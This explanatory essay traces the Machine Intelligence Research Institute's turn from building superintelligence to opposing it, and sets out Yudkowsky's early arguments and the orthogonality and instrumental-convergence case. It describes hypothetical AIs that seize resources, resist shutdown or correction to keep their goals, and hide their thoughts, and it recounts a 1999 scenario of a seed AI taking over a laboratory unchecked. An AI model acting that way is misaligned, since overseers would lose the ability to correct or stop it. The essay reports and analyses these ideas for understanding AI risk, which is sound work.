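# How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went from building superintelligence to opposing it

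## What is the institute, and what did it change its mind about?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. On a page about its history, MIRI describes its founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". It now opposes that goal. On the same page, it calls human extinction the default outcome if companies build such AI, and concludes that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone works out how to make it safe.

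The institute changed its aim twice. In its first few years, it stopped trying to build smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible and set out to build it safely. Starting around 2020, its leaders lost hope that anyone would learn to do that in time, and the institute now asks everyone to hold off on building it.

### A small organisation

The institute has never been large. In May 2004 the Singularity Institute's newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), carried an appeal for donors to match $10,000 in gifts. The money would go towards "a subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and the first pledge was for $2,000. ProPublica's compilation of the institute's tax filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, shows spending of about $645,000 in 2010 and a peak of $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025* shows spending of $7.66 million that year, which brings the total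 from 2010 through 2025 to roughly $61 million. The institute had 28 employees in 2024, according to MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025).

Its income has been uneven. Contributions reached $25.8 million in 2021, and nearly $20 million of that came in cryptocurrency from two donors, one anonymous and the other Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The institute has drawn on those reserves since then, and its net assets fell from $29.6 million at the end of 2021 to $12.4 million at the end of 2025. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* also lists among the largest donors the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, the foundation of the investor Peter Thiel, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had given over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

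Yudkowsky was twenty when the institute began and has been there ever since, though other people have mostly run it. Tyler Emerson was executive director from March 2004 to early 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a detailed chronology that Issa Rice started. In those years the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained Thiel as a donor and started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Michael Vassar was president from 2009 to 2012. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by that November. Timelines credits him with making the institute, which had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more professional. He also oversaw the sale of the Summit and the change of name, which the institute announced on 30 January 2013. From then on it put less effort into public outreach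 and more into mathematics.

Nate Soares, who was working at Google when he attended an institute workshop in December 2013, succeeded Muehlhauser in June 2015. In 2023 Malo Bourgon became chief executive, Soares president and Yudkowsky chair of the board. The institute says the first change of mind was Yudkowsky's, and it attributes the loss of hope in 2020 to "MIRI leadership" as a whole.

### Superintelligence, alignment and the intelligence explosion

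*The Problem* (2024), MIRI's long introduction to its present views, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Such an AI would greatly exceed the best humans at essentially all mental work, so a program that only beats everyone at chess or does the work of one good scientist would not qualify. The institute's older documents often use a looser phrase, "smarter-than-human intelligence". In 2004, the institute said on its website that such intelligence might come from enhancing human brains or wiring them to computers.

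Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. This is separate from making the system capable. If a company trains a program to raise its sales, and the program does so by deceiving customers in ways the company never wanted, the program may be very good at its job and still be misaligned. The word came into use more than a decade after the institute's founding. Until about 2014 the institute spoke of Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence designed to be benevolent and to stay so. Staying benevolent mattered because the institute expected the system to rewrite itself, and a system that can change its own design might also change its goals.

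That expectation goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who wrote *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1964. People usually cite a single paragraph of it, but jefftk (2026) read the whole paper for *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine would be better at it than its makers. It should therefore be able to design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

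"Unquestionably" is too strong. The argument makes it plausible that the second machine would be better than the first, but an explosion also depends on how much each machine improves on the one before. Suppose the first redesign adds ten points of ability and each later one adds half as much as the last. The gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If every redesign adds at least as much as the last, there is no such ceiling. The time each redesign takes also matters, because gains spread over a century would not be an explosion.

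The institute's own case relies more on the nature of computers. Engineers can redesign and update software even after they release it, so MIRI expects an AI could alter itself much faster and more deeply than a person can. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. *The Problem* also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing it better than any human.

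All this makes it hard to believe that AI would stall for long at the level of the best scientists. It is weaker evidence about how fast AI would improve beyond that level. AlphaGo Zero became strong by playing against itself under fixed rules, with a clear winner in each game, and it did not redesign itself.

Good said his remark about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper with a sentence that people rarely quote: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." On jefftk's reading, Good feared that humanity would otherwise destroy itself.

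### The two turns

The institute's original view was close to Good's opening sentence. When it obtained charitable status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity", the institute's term for the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. It planned to design and teach a seed AI, an initial program that could improve its own design and from which a superintelligence would grow. The term "Singularity" refers to the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics stop working. The institute argued that everyone's picture of the future would similarly fail once smarter minds existed.

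The institute's first change of mind made Good's condition its main concern. MIRI writes that sometime between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky realised that aligning smarter-than-human AI with human values would be a problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to it. The institute still wanted superintelligence to exist. In its 2011 strategic plan, the Singularity Institute said that vastly more intelligent agents "could bring unprecedented well-being to Earth and beyond" if someone programmed them with stable, beneficial goals.

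During these middle years the institute also considered not building superintelligence, but thought this unpromising. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which dates from when it was still called the Singularity Institute, argues that safe AI could do a great deal of good, for instance by helping to eradicate diseases, and would give an advantage to whoever had it. These benefits "would make a restrictive global treaty very difficult to enforce", so the institute chose to promote Friendly AI.

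By the time of its 2024 strategy, MIRI was trying to persuade governments and the public to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 its Technical Governance Team drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. With this second change of mind, the institute came to support the kind of measure it had once thought nearly unenforceable. MIRI's reason is that the alternative has failed, because alignment "is not on track to be solved" before the leading companies build smarter-than-human AI. MIRI does not claim in its short history of itself that treaties have become easier to enforce.

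### The mission on the tax forms

American charities state their purpose in a yearly return to the Internal Revenue Service. These statements are dated and public, so they are a useful check on an organisation's later account of itself. Timelines gives the wording for the first four rows below. The last row comes from the institute's 2024 filing, which it signed in November 2025.

| Filing years | Stated mission |
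|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence"; also to support research and a research community concerned with "Safe and Friendly" AI |
| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence"; also to foster a research community, and to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |
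| From 2013 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", by means of research, raising awareness, advice and, "as necessary", implementing such an intelligence "with humane, stable goals" |
| 2024 | The same as in 2013 |

The biggest change was in what the institute said it would do. In 2000 it said it would "create" an AI, and in 2007 that it would "develop" one. In 2010 it said it would develop only "the theory and particulars" of one, which falls short of building a working machine. In 2013 it said that smarter-than-human intelligence might be created anywhere, and that its own job was to make sure this went well. Building AI itself was now the last item on a list, to be done only "as necessary".

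In 2000, the only safety requirement in the institute's mission statement was that the AI be "Friendly". By 2007 that word had moved to the second sentence, and by 2010 it was gone. "Safe" was added in 2007 and removed in 2013, together with "self-improving". Human survival, now the institute's main concern, appears only in the wording used from 2010 to 2012, and no version mentions stopping anyone from building superintelligence.

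The institute's current short history of itself is broadly accurate, but it omits the founders' plan to build superintelligence themselves, which they had described to the tax authorities in these forms. The history's phrase "accelerating progress" could also describe a group that hands out grants or runs conferences.

The forms also make the first turn harder to date. The institute says that Yudkowsky saw the alignment problem between 2000 and 2003, yet "Friendly" is in the mission from the start. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already described the design features a benevolent AI would need. So the founders had been thinking about benevolence from the outset, and what changed was probably their view of how hard it would be to achieve. The intention to build also outlasted the turn, since "create" stayed on the form until 2006. In April 2004, a year after the period in which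 the institute now places its change of mind, Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied a passage from the institute's website that still described it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity".

The sharpest apparent conflict is in the latest filing, for 2024. MIRI wants AI development stopped, yet the filing says it may, if necessary, build a smarter-than-human intelligence. The same page lists a paper on how to verify international agreements about AI development. Probably nobody has reread the paragraph, which still contains an error from 2013, when the institute undertook to advise "researchers, leasers and laypeople", presumably meaning "leaders". At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) told supporters that its mission was to address the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI, and did not mention building any.

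The institute's change of mind shows more clearly in the text it does revise. In the 2024 version of *Transparency and Financials*, MIRI called it imperative to work towards "a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs". The 2026 version no longer has that sentence. The institute's spending also shifted from research to outreach. In 2024 it spent $3.2 million on research and $1.8 million on outreach. In 2025, the year Yudkowsky and Soares published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it spent $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach, and its advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,309. The notes to the 2025 accounts still describe the institute's work as research into "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

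## Why did the founders want superintelligence as soon as possible?

The plan to build superintelligence quickly was older than the institute, and nearly all the written arguments for it are Yudkowsky's. As a teenager, he borrowed a library book in which Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that history would reach "a kind of singularity". In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then knowing how he would spend the rest of his own life. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge had also called the creation of smarter-than-human minds imminent.

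At 17, Yudkowsky announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to outgrow human limits through technology. The announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), promised readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

The essay opened with an argument about the speed of computers, which Papworth (2005) copied onto her blog in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years. Suppose that AIs as able as people take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes four, so within four years of the first human-level machine there would be no limit to the speed. Yudkowsky expected computers to match the brain's raw processing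 power in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner.

The argument assumes that faster chips require only thought. But someone also has to build the factories and run the experiments, and those take months however fast the designer thinks. By 1998 Yudkowsky was saying he had got large parts of the essay wrong.

### The race against nanotechnology

In 1999, Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology as the reason to hurry. The essay's claim about speed would not have been a reason even if it had been right. Nanotechnology here meant machines that build things molecule by molecule. Such a machine could copy itself, so a weapon of this kind might spread across the planet and consume all life. He thought these weapons were close, and that a war fought with them would probably kill everyone.

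In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) did not think anyone could hold the weapons back, since one of his rules was that trying to suppress a technology only does more damage. He concluded that the world needed a mind able to prevent the catastrophe, and needed it before the weapons arrived. He defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human mind with enough power to do this, and failure as any event that sterilised the Earth. In a post headed *purpose of AIs*, Yudkowsky (1999) admitted that nobody could know what such minds would do, but wrote that creating them was "probably better than sticking with human minds until we manage to blow ourselves up".

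An enhanced human might have served just as well as an AI, but he ruled that out because it would take too long. Turning a person into a superintelligence would require far more advanced nanotechnology than destroying the world would. He estimated it would happen in 2025 at the earliest, and more realistically in 2040.

*Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, 1999) quotes and disputes his other estimates, which date from March 1999. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. He thought a nanotechnological war could happen as early as 2003 and would realistically come before 2015. A seed AI could take off as early as 2006, but he considered 2020 more realistic. On the realistic dates, the war would come first and humanity would lose. So in the *Plan* he set a target of 2010 for finishing the AI, and preferably 2005. He described this as a deadline rather than a forecast.

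Lyle Burkhead, another subscriber, told the participants they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky (1999) answered that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, "so why not a 10% chance, or a 70% chance, or a 95% chance?" This is a fair reply to someone who thinks extinction is impossible, but it doesn't support 70% over 10%, and the case for haste depended on the probability being high.

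He was also prepared to evade a government ban on AI research, the kind of law his institute now asks for. He thought a complete ban unlikely in the United States, but he wanted the project to keep copies of its work offshore and to be able to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If all else failed, it might go underground and take code from anonymous contributors.

### What ten years of delay would cost

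Suppose, for illustration, that each year without superintelligence carries a 5% risk of a war that kills everyone, and that superintelligence would end this risk. The chance of surviving ten years without it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so waiting ten years means about a 40% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky's own estimate was slightly worse. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70% over the 21 years to 2020, which is about 5.6% a year if the risk is spread evenly.

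That calculation assumes the AI is harmless. den Otter thought Yudkowsky was wrong to fear nanotechnology more than superintelligence, because nanotechnology was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", whereas nobody could resist a superintelligence. He proposed fleeing to Mars and holding off the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself, which made him easy to dismiss. But his objection holds without that plan, and counting the danger from the AI can change the result of the calculation.

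| Chance that the AI itself kills everyone | Survival if built now | Survival if built in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 60% |
| 50% whenever anyone builds it | 50% | 30% |
| 50% now, 10% after ten years of work on safety | 50% | 54% |
| 80% now, 20% after ten years of work on safety | 20% | 48% |

In a reply to den Otter the same day, Yudkowsky (1999) said the best course was to build AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of how likely it was to be hostile. He preferred the risk of a superintelligence to that of "ravenous goo" because a superintelligence might be benevolent. He also thought that if AIs turned out hostile, superintelligences that had started as people would almost certainly be hostile too.

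If the danger from AI is the same whenever anyone builds it, he was right, because that danger lowers the chance of survival by the same proportion whether people build it now or wait. His calculation left out the possibility that people could use the extra years to make the AI less dangerous. With that included, waiting can be the better choice even with a 5% risk of war every year. But if ten years of work only reduced the danger from 50% to 40%, building AI immediately would still give the better chance of survival, 50% rather than 36%.

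### Why he expected the AI to be good

Yudkowsky saw nothing useful to do with extra years before superintelligence because he expected a sufficiently intelligent mind to find out what is right and act on it. He had worked out an argument for this by December 1996, when he replied to someone who thought he sounded religious.

In that post, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), he started with a man who crosses a room to get a tissue so that he can blow his nose and stop an itch. Each goal gets its justification from the next, until the chain ends in something that evolution or upbringing put there without justification. He argued that a much smarter mind would routinely question all its goals, notice that the last ones had no support, and look for a goal that justifies itself. If there is one, it should hold for every mind. Until the mind found that goal, its best goal would be to keep looking.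 Rules built in by programmers, like the Laws of Robotics in science fiction, could only interfere with the search.

He said the mind would be ethical "depending on" whether the goal it discovered could override the goals it already had. In the 1990s he treated this condition as a detail, but he later gave up the whole argument over roughly this issue.

By January 1999 Yudkowsky was calling this view Externalism. In *Re: Subjective Morality*, Yudkowsky (1999) described questions of right and wrong as questions of fact, like the mass of a particle, and said that nobody yet knows the answers. He was building superintelligences so that they could tell him. The next day he suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI", a superintelligence. Under that definition, a superintelligence is moral whatever it does, even if people do not survive it.

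In 1996 Yudkowsky had believed that human life had objective value, so an ethical superintelligence would spare people. By September 1998 he was still sure it would be ethical, but he no longer ruled out that it would take humanity apart for spare atoms. He wrote that his dedication was much the same whether the odds of such outcomes were 0% or 90%. He reasoned that if life had no meaning, no outcome was better than any other, so he could ignore that possibility when deciding what to do. If the superintelligence killed people because that was right, he was prepared to accept it. The risk that an AI would kill people was therefore a reason for delay only if the AI would be making a moral mistake, and he expected superintelligences not to make moral mistakes.

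The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, told Yudkowsky in December 1998 that he was not at all certain superintelligence implied morality, since some very intelligent people are very wicked. Bostrom wanted designers to build in strong moral drives that gave great weight to human survival. Yudkowsky called this exactly the wrong answer. If the programmers defined "human" too rigidly, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote, the AI might keep people alive forever, forbid them to change even enough to escape boredom, and leave them screaming. He thought people should program the AI to seek correct answers, and that making sure it was kind to humans would be immoral.

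This is close to the worry behind the institute's later research, that people cannot write down what they value without leaving something out. Yudkowsky took it as a reason to specify no values and trust the AI's reasoning. He admitted he had no idea where the reasoning would end up if it did not converge on the truth. Bostrom (1998) proposed safeguards such as a clause letting people overrule the system by democratic decision. He added that people should favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because they want to survive.

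Yudkowsky also had an engineering argument that did not depend on objective morality. In *Posthuman mind control*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed that he could write an AI with no initial goals. Its choices would come from its knowledge and reasoning, so they would change as it became more intelligent. The next month, Yudkowsky (1999) added that values imposed as special cases would be hard to preserve when the AI changed its own architecture. This second point is a good one, and it is an equally good reason not to build such a machine in a hurry.

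In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2004) later suspected that he had found all this so persuasive because he was reacting against his parents and others, who kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. His belief was weakening by April 2001, when he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of what advocates of the Singularity had in common. He still thought it "probably true" that superintelligent meant super-ethical. But he called it "unknown" whether this would amount to kindness and love, and said the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated".

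### How a seed AI would take off

"Coding a Transhuman AI", which Yudkowsky first published in 1998, contained the design for the seed AI. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained how he expected it to grow. The AI's efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. More intelligence lets it improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again. As with Good's ultraintelligent machine, the outcome depends on whether the gains shrink from one round to the next. Yudkowsky called the place where they stop shrinking the "Transcend Point".

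He expected the AI to stall first at architecture, the overall design of the program. An AI could give itself new abilities if it understood its own architecture, but otherwise it could only make existing parts run faster. His precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that improved its own rules of thumb and did well at tasks from games to circuit design. Eurisko got stuck when it needed to program itself for new kinds of problem.

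The transhumanist philosopher Max More doubted that a human-level AI would soon become a superhuman one. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised, and he strengthened it by adding that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, so there might be a barrier at that level that would stop machines too. He replied that human intelligence has never been applied to rewiring the human brain. Genes direct the wiring through a process much less clever than a person, so the human level is weak evidence of where a mind that redesigns itself would stop. He also expected an AI to have something like a visual cortex for code, whereas human programmers, without one, work like blind painters. Even so, he allowed that a shortage of computing power could hold an AI at the human level for up to ten years.

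The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky what his estimates of very fast growth were based on, if not on comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. In *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had designed the AI himself and was explaining how he expected it to behave. But he had not built it, so his expectations were untested.

In October 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how he hoped the day of the Singularity would go. In *The next 100 months* (1999), the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, starts a seed AI on the world's spare computers on 8 January 2008. The AI begins to rewrite itself wholesale at 9 a.m. and takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement an hour later. By 2 p.m. the Singularity has happened everywhere. The institute's press release has avoided the word "Singularity", so there is "no time to panic".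 Nobody checks the AI's goals at any point in this schedule.

### A private team and a programming language

In January 2000 Yudkowsky wrote in the *Plan* that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding to build. He proposed that volunteers develop the core of the AI as open-source software. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and their improvements would go back into the common code. In time the software would understand programs well enough to rewrite its own code, and the institute would build the seed AI from the best version.

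He dropped most of this within months. In May he announced a new version of the design to the mailing list in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), which said that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". According to Timelines, he marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete on 1 September, five weeks after the institute's founding. A note added at the top said that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages, because a better understanding of the problem might let them do it with fewer resources. The open-source industry became the fallback. The change was based on a document rather than a working program. It also suited an organisation with three founders and very little money.

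The institute did start on one piece of the old plan, a programming language called Flare. The *Plan* had called the first version of Flare the easiest and most conventional project on its timeline. Flare was to use XML, a text format that labels each piece of information, to store programs, their data and their state while running. Anyone, including an AI, could then attach notes to any part of a program, which Yudkowsky thought was closer to how people think. In 2000 he had half a megabyte of notes and no finished design, and accused himself of "aggravated vaporware", advertising software that does not exist. The institute formally launched development in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin and cancelled it in 2003.

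### What happened to the dates

His earliest date for a nanotechnological war was 2003, but no war came that year, and Flare ended. The target year of 2010 passed without a seed AI. By 2020, his realistic date for one, the institute's leaders were beginning to lose hope that anyone would learn to make superintelligence safe in time.

His forecast for AI was wrong mainly about how it would be built. He had dismissed the idea that a mind could come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, but today's leading systems, huge neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, are much closer to that idea than to his hand-built architecture. He was right that writing software would be one of the first things AI was good for, and that companies would pay for it.

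His forecast for nanotechnology did worse. Humanity's survival does not refute him, since he gave it up to a 30% chance. But eleven years after the date he considered realistic, nobody has shown that they can build the self-replicating weapon, let alone fought a war with it. In his argument, that weapon was the only reason delay was dangerous. The world has now waited sixteen years past his target date for the seed AI, and the war has not happened.

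## Why did alignment become the problem on which everything else depended?

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000, when he still expected any superintelligence to find out what is right and do it. His argument for building one quickly had ignored the possibility that life is meaningless, since no outcome would then be better than another. But Yudkowsky (2008), in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, recalls thinking that Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute, would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless.

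Let p be the chance that there is a morality which every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey, and let V be the value of the world such a mind would create. In the old argument, building a superintelligence was worth p × V + (1 − p) × 0. Atkins's preference makes the second term negative, because an AI that kills people who want to live has done something bad by their standards even if no such morality exists, and so the decision depends on how large p is.

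In 2000, Yudkowsky saw only a small hole in a theory that otherwise satisfied him, and he set out to patch it with a fallback morality that programmers could write into the AI. He later thought his reasons mattered much less than the work itself, which made him think for the first time about how anyone would put a morality into code.

### Benevolence as a design task

The patch grew into *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length work that the institute launched on 15 June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky ruled out any method that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a method would fail as the AI improved.

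He distinguished three problems. Getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly was "content", getting it to learn what is good was "acquisition", and getting it to want to learn was "structure". He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI, because any AI clever enough to be dangerous would already be good at learning. He therefore had little interest in lists of rules. He was nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes, so he wanted the AI to treat what they told it as evidence about what is good. If they gave it a bad rule, the AI could weigh that rule against everything else it had learned from them and correct the mistake.

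He also designed for bad conditions, assuming that the AI might become superintelligent within weeks or hours and be able to hide its thoughts. It might also have its own nanotechnology and so not need to bargain with anyone. Nobody would be able to shut down a faulty first version, so the design had to work the first time.

Despite all this, he was confident. He expected even a reckless project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, because "there isn't that much to be done". He hoped to look back and say that "we won this cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin." He also saw no benefit in waiting. More computing power would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly, so delay would help careless builders most.

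He opposed regulation because he did not believe anyone could write a legally enforceable law that would guarantee a Friendly AI. He also thought "relinquishment", in which humanity gives up a dangerous technology altogether, was impossible for AI. He wanted anyone who claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing to get rid of nuclear weapons first, as a test.

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky (2008) harshly criticized his own thinking from this period. He had adopted Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that his old view of morality was wrong. This let him admit a 10% chance of error, then 20%, and repair his arguments after each small admission. He still planned to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

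### The realisation of late 2002

Yudkowsky (2008) says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he lost his confidence because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. He had been working on a paper about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites because evolution is blind and people look ahead. The story added a third case, an imaginary physical effect that made a chosen outcome happen by constraining the events leading up to it. It had no mind and did not evolve. He asked what all three had in common and concluded that each steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process.

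The change of vocabulary mattered because "goal" suggests someone who wants something and might question whether it is worth wanting, which nobody expects of a physical effect. Yudkowsky now pictured an AI as a model that predicts the outcome of each possible action, combined with a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. The same model with a different utility function would steer the world toward different outcomes. Until then, he had not been sure that a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

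He then looked again at his 1997 design and decided that, as far as it was coherent at all, it would have wiped out humanity and converted everything it could reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run. He had wanted the AI to search for a self-justifying goal. Computers and energy would help with that search and with almost any goal it might find, so the AI would collect them, and if no such goal exists, it would never stop.

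Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this to late 2002 and says he knew at once that he had to stop. He had built careful arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake, but now realized that a good argument for taking a risk does not reduce the risk. From then on, his rule was not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that people who try to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design will probably miss important things. *Creating Friendly AI* supports his objection, since in June 2006 Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps his rederivation of a standard statistical result.

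Yudkowsky did not conclude that AI was the wrong route. In a message from 9 December 2002, which a reader of the 2008 post quoted, he offered his ideas on enhancing human intelligence to anyone who could spend at least $100 million a year on them. But he thought humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects, and computers kept getting faster.

### When the change happened

Accounts give different dates partly because they refer to different events. "Friendly" appears in the institute's earliest mission statement because by 2000 Yudkowsky was already working on the fallback morality. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) wrote that he did not acknowledge that the problem existed until he was twenty, his age when the institute began. By April 2001 the institute was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects, as Yudkowsky announced.

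Yudkowsky came to believe later that the problem was hard and had to come before everything else. He warned in 2008 that he was unsure of the order of these events and even of the years, so his memory is not the best evidence for when this happened. Documents from the time place the change between June 2001 and May 2003, a range that includes late 2002. In June 2001 he thought there was not much to be done. In May 2003 he told a critic that finding a model of Friendly AI that works "is very hard", and that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them too.

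MIRI's range of 2000 to 2003 is therefore right, as long as it means that Yudkowsky acknowledged the problem in 2000 and changed his plan in 2002. Some histories give 2005, which is at least two years too late. His view of government changed much less, and in 2008 he still thought the arguments against regulating technology were more or less correct.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky did not set out his new reasoning as a list, and the first two premises got their present names from Nick Bostrom in 2012. Put in order, it runs:

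1. Orthogonality: almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
2. Instrumental convergence: very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and keeping its goal unchanged.
3. Complexity of value: what people care about has a great many parts, and no short rule covers them.
4. Irreversibility: once a superintelligence with the wrong goal is running, nobody can correct it or switch it off.

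The conclusion is that someone must solve alignment before a superintelligence exists.

Instrumental convergence explains how an AI could kill people without having anything against them. *Creating Friendly AI* mentions a sceptics' story about an AI whose only task is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in pure mathematics. The AI turns the solar system into computers to work on the problem, killing humanity in the process. An AI whose goal was to make paperclips would also need matter and energy, and either AI would achieve less if somebody switched it off.

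Yudkowsky's 2004 essay represents the complexity of human values as a sum of components, U₁ + U₂ + U₃ and so on, one for each of the hundreds of drives in human psychology. Programmers who try to give an AI ten great moral principles will copy ten components, with errors, and leave out the rest. The omissions matter because the AI will give up any amount of what it does not value for a little more of what it does. Suppose that people value safety and liberty, but the AI values only safety. It will choose a world with 91 units of safety and no liberty over one with 90 units of safety and 80 of liberty.

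Without orthogonality, any superintelligence would arrive at the right goal by itself, so its builders could leave alignment to the machine. But the argument needs only a weak form of this premise, that a superintelligence can have a goal that is disastrous for people and that its builders can give it one by accident. Without instrumental convergence, many wrong goals would be harmless. An AI whose goal was to count grains of sand, for example, might leave everybody alone. Goals that directly concern people would still be dangerous.

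The conclusion would hold even if human values were simple. If they fitted into one sentence, somebody would still have to write that sentence into the AI before switching it on, though this might not take long. The reason to expect years of work is that human values are complex.

The argument for solving alignment first assumes that people could not correct a superintelligence after it went wrong. If they could, they would be able to learn by trial and error, as engineers do with most machines. The assumption follows in part from instrumental convergence, because an AI that acts to preserve its goal will resist correction. For that resistance to succeed, the AI must also become much more capable than the people trying to stop it before they notice the error. Yudkowsky relied on the intelligence explosion for this step. In 2001 he called a very rapid rise in intelligence both the most likely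 outcome and the prudent one to plan for. If AI improves slowly enough for people to find its mistakes while they can still overrule it, the case for solving everything in advance is much weaker.

### Could a superintelligence discover what is right?

Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, and some of them reject orthogonality. They can make a stronger argument than Yudkowsky did in the 1990s. People discovered that slavery is wrong partly by reasoning about it, much as they discovered truths of arithmetic. A superintelligence would reason better than people do, so it should discover more moral truths, more reliably. Recognising a decisive reason against an act also motivates a rational agent not to do it. Someone who admits that an act is monstrous, has no answer to the case against it and does it anyway is reasoning badly, and a machine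 that reasoned this badly about everything it did would hardly be superintelligent.

Humans offer some support for this. Evolution shaped them to leave descendants, yet they thought about what they wanted and invented contraception.

The weak step is the one from knowing a moral truth to acting on it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, says his younger self had assumed, without noticing, that a logic able to compel any mind must be what people mean by "right". An AI that ranks its actions by the number of paperclips they produce could understand ethics perfectly. It could even write an excellent book on ethics if the royalties would help it make more paperclips. Even if such a machine is not fully rational, as a moral realist may argue, it can still design weapons and win wars, and those abilities make it dangerous. By 2004 Yudkowsky thought "Really Powerful Optimization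 Process" was a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence".

When people use contraception, they put other desires, such as love and comfort, which also evolved, ahead of the reproduction that evolution selected for. A machine with a single goal has no other desires that could lead it to reject that goal, so contraception isn't evidence that it would.

A less ambitious but more damaging criticism is that orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, not about how likely engineers are to build a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. Engineers will not choose its goal at random. They might teach it from human examples and end up with something close to human values. Orthogonality removes a guarantee that things will go well, but predicting that they will go badly requires an argument about how machines get their goals.

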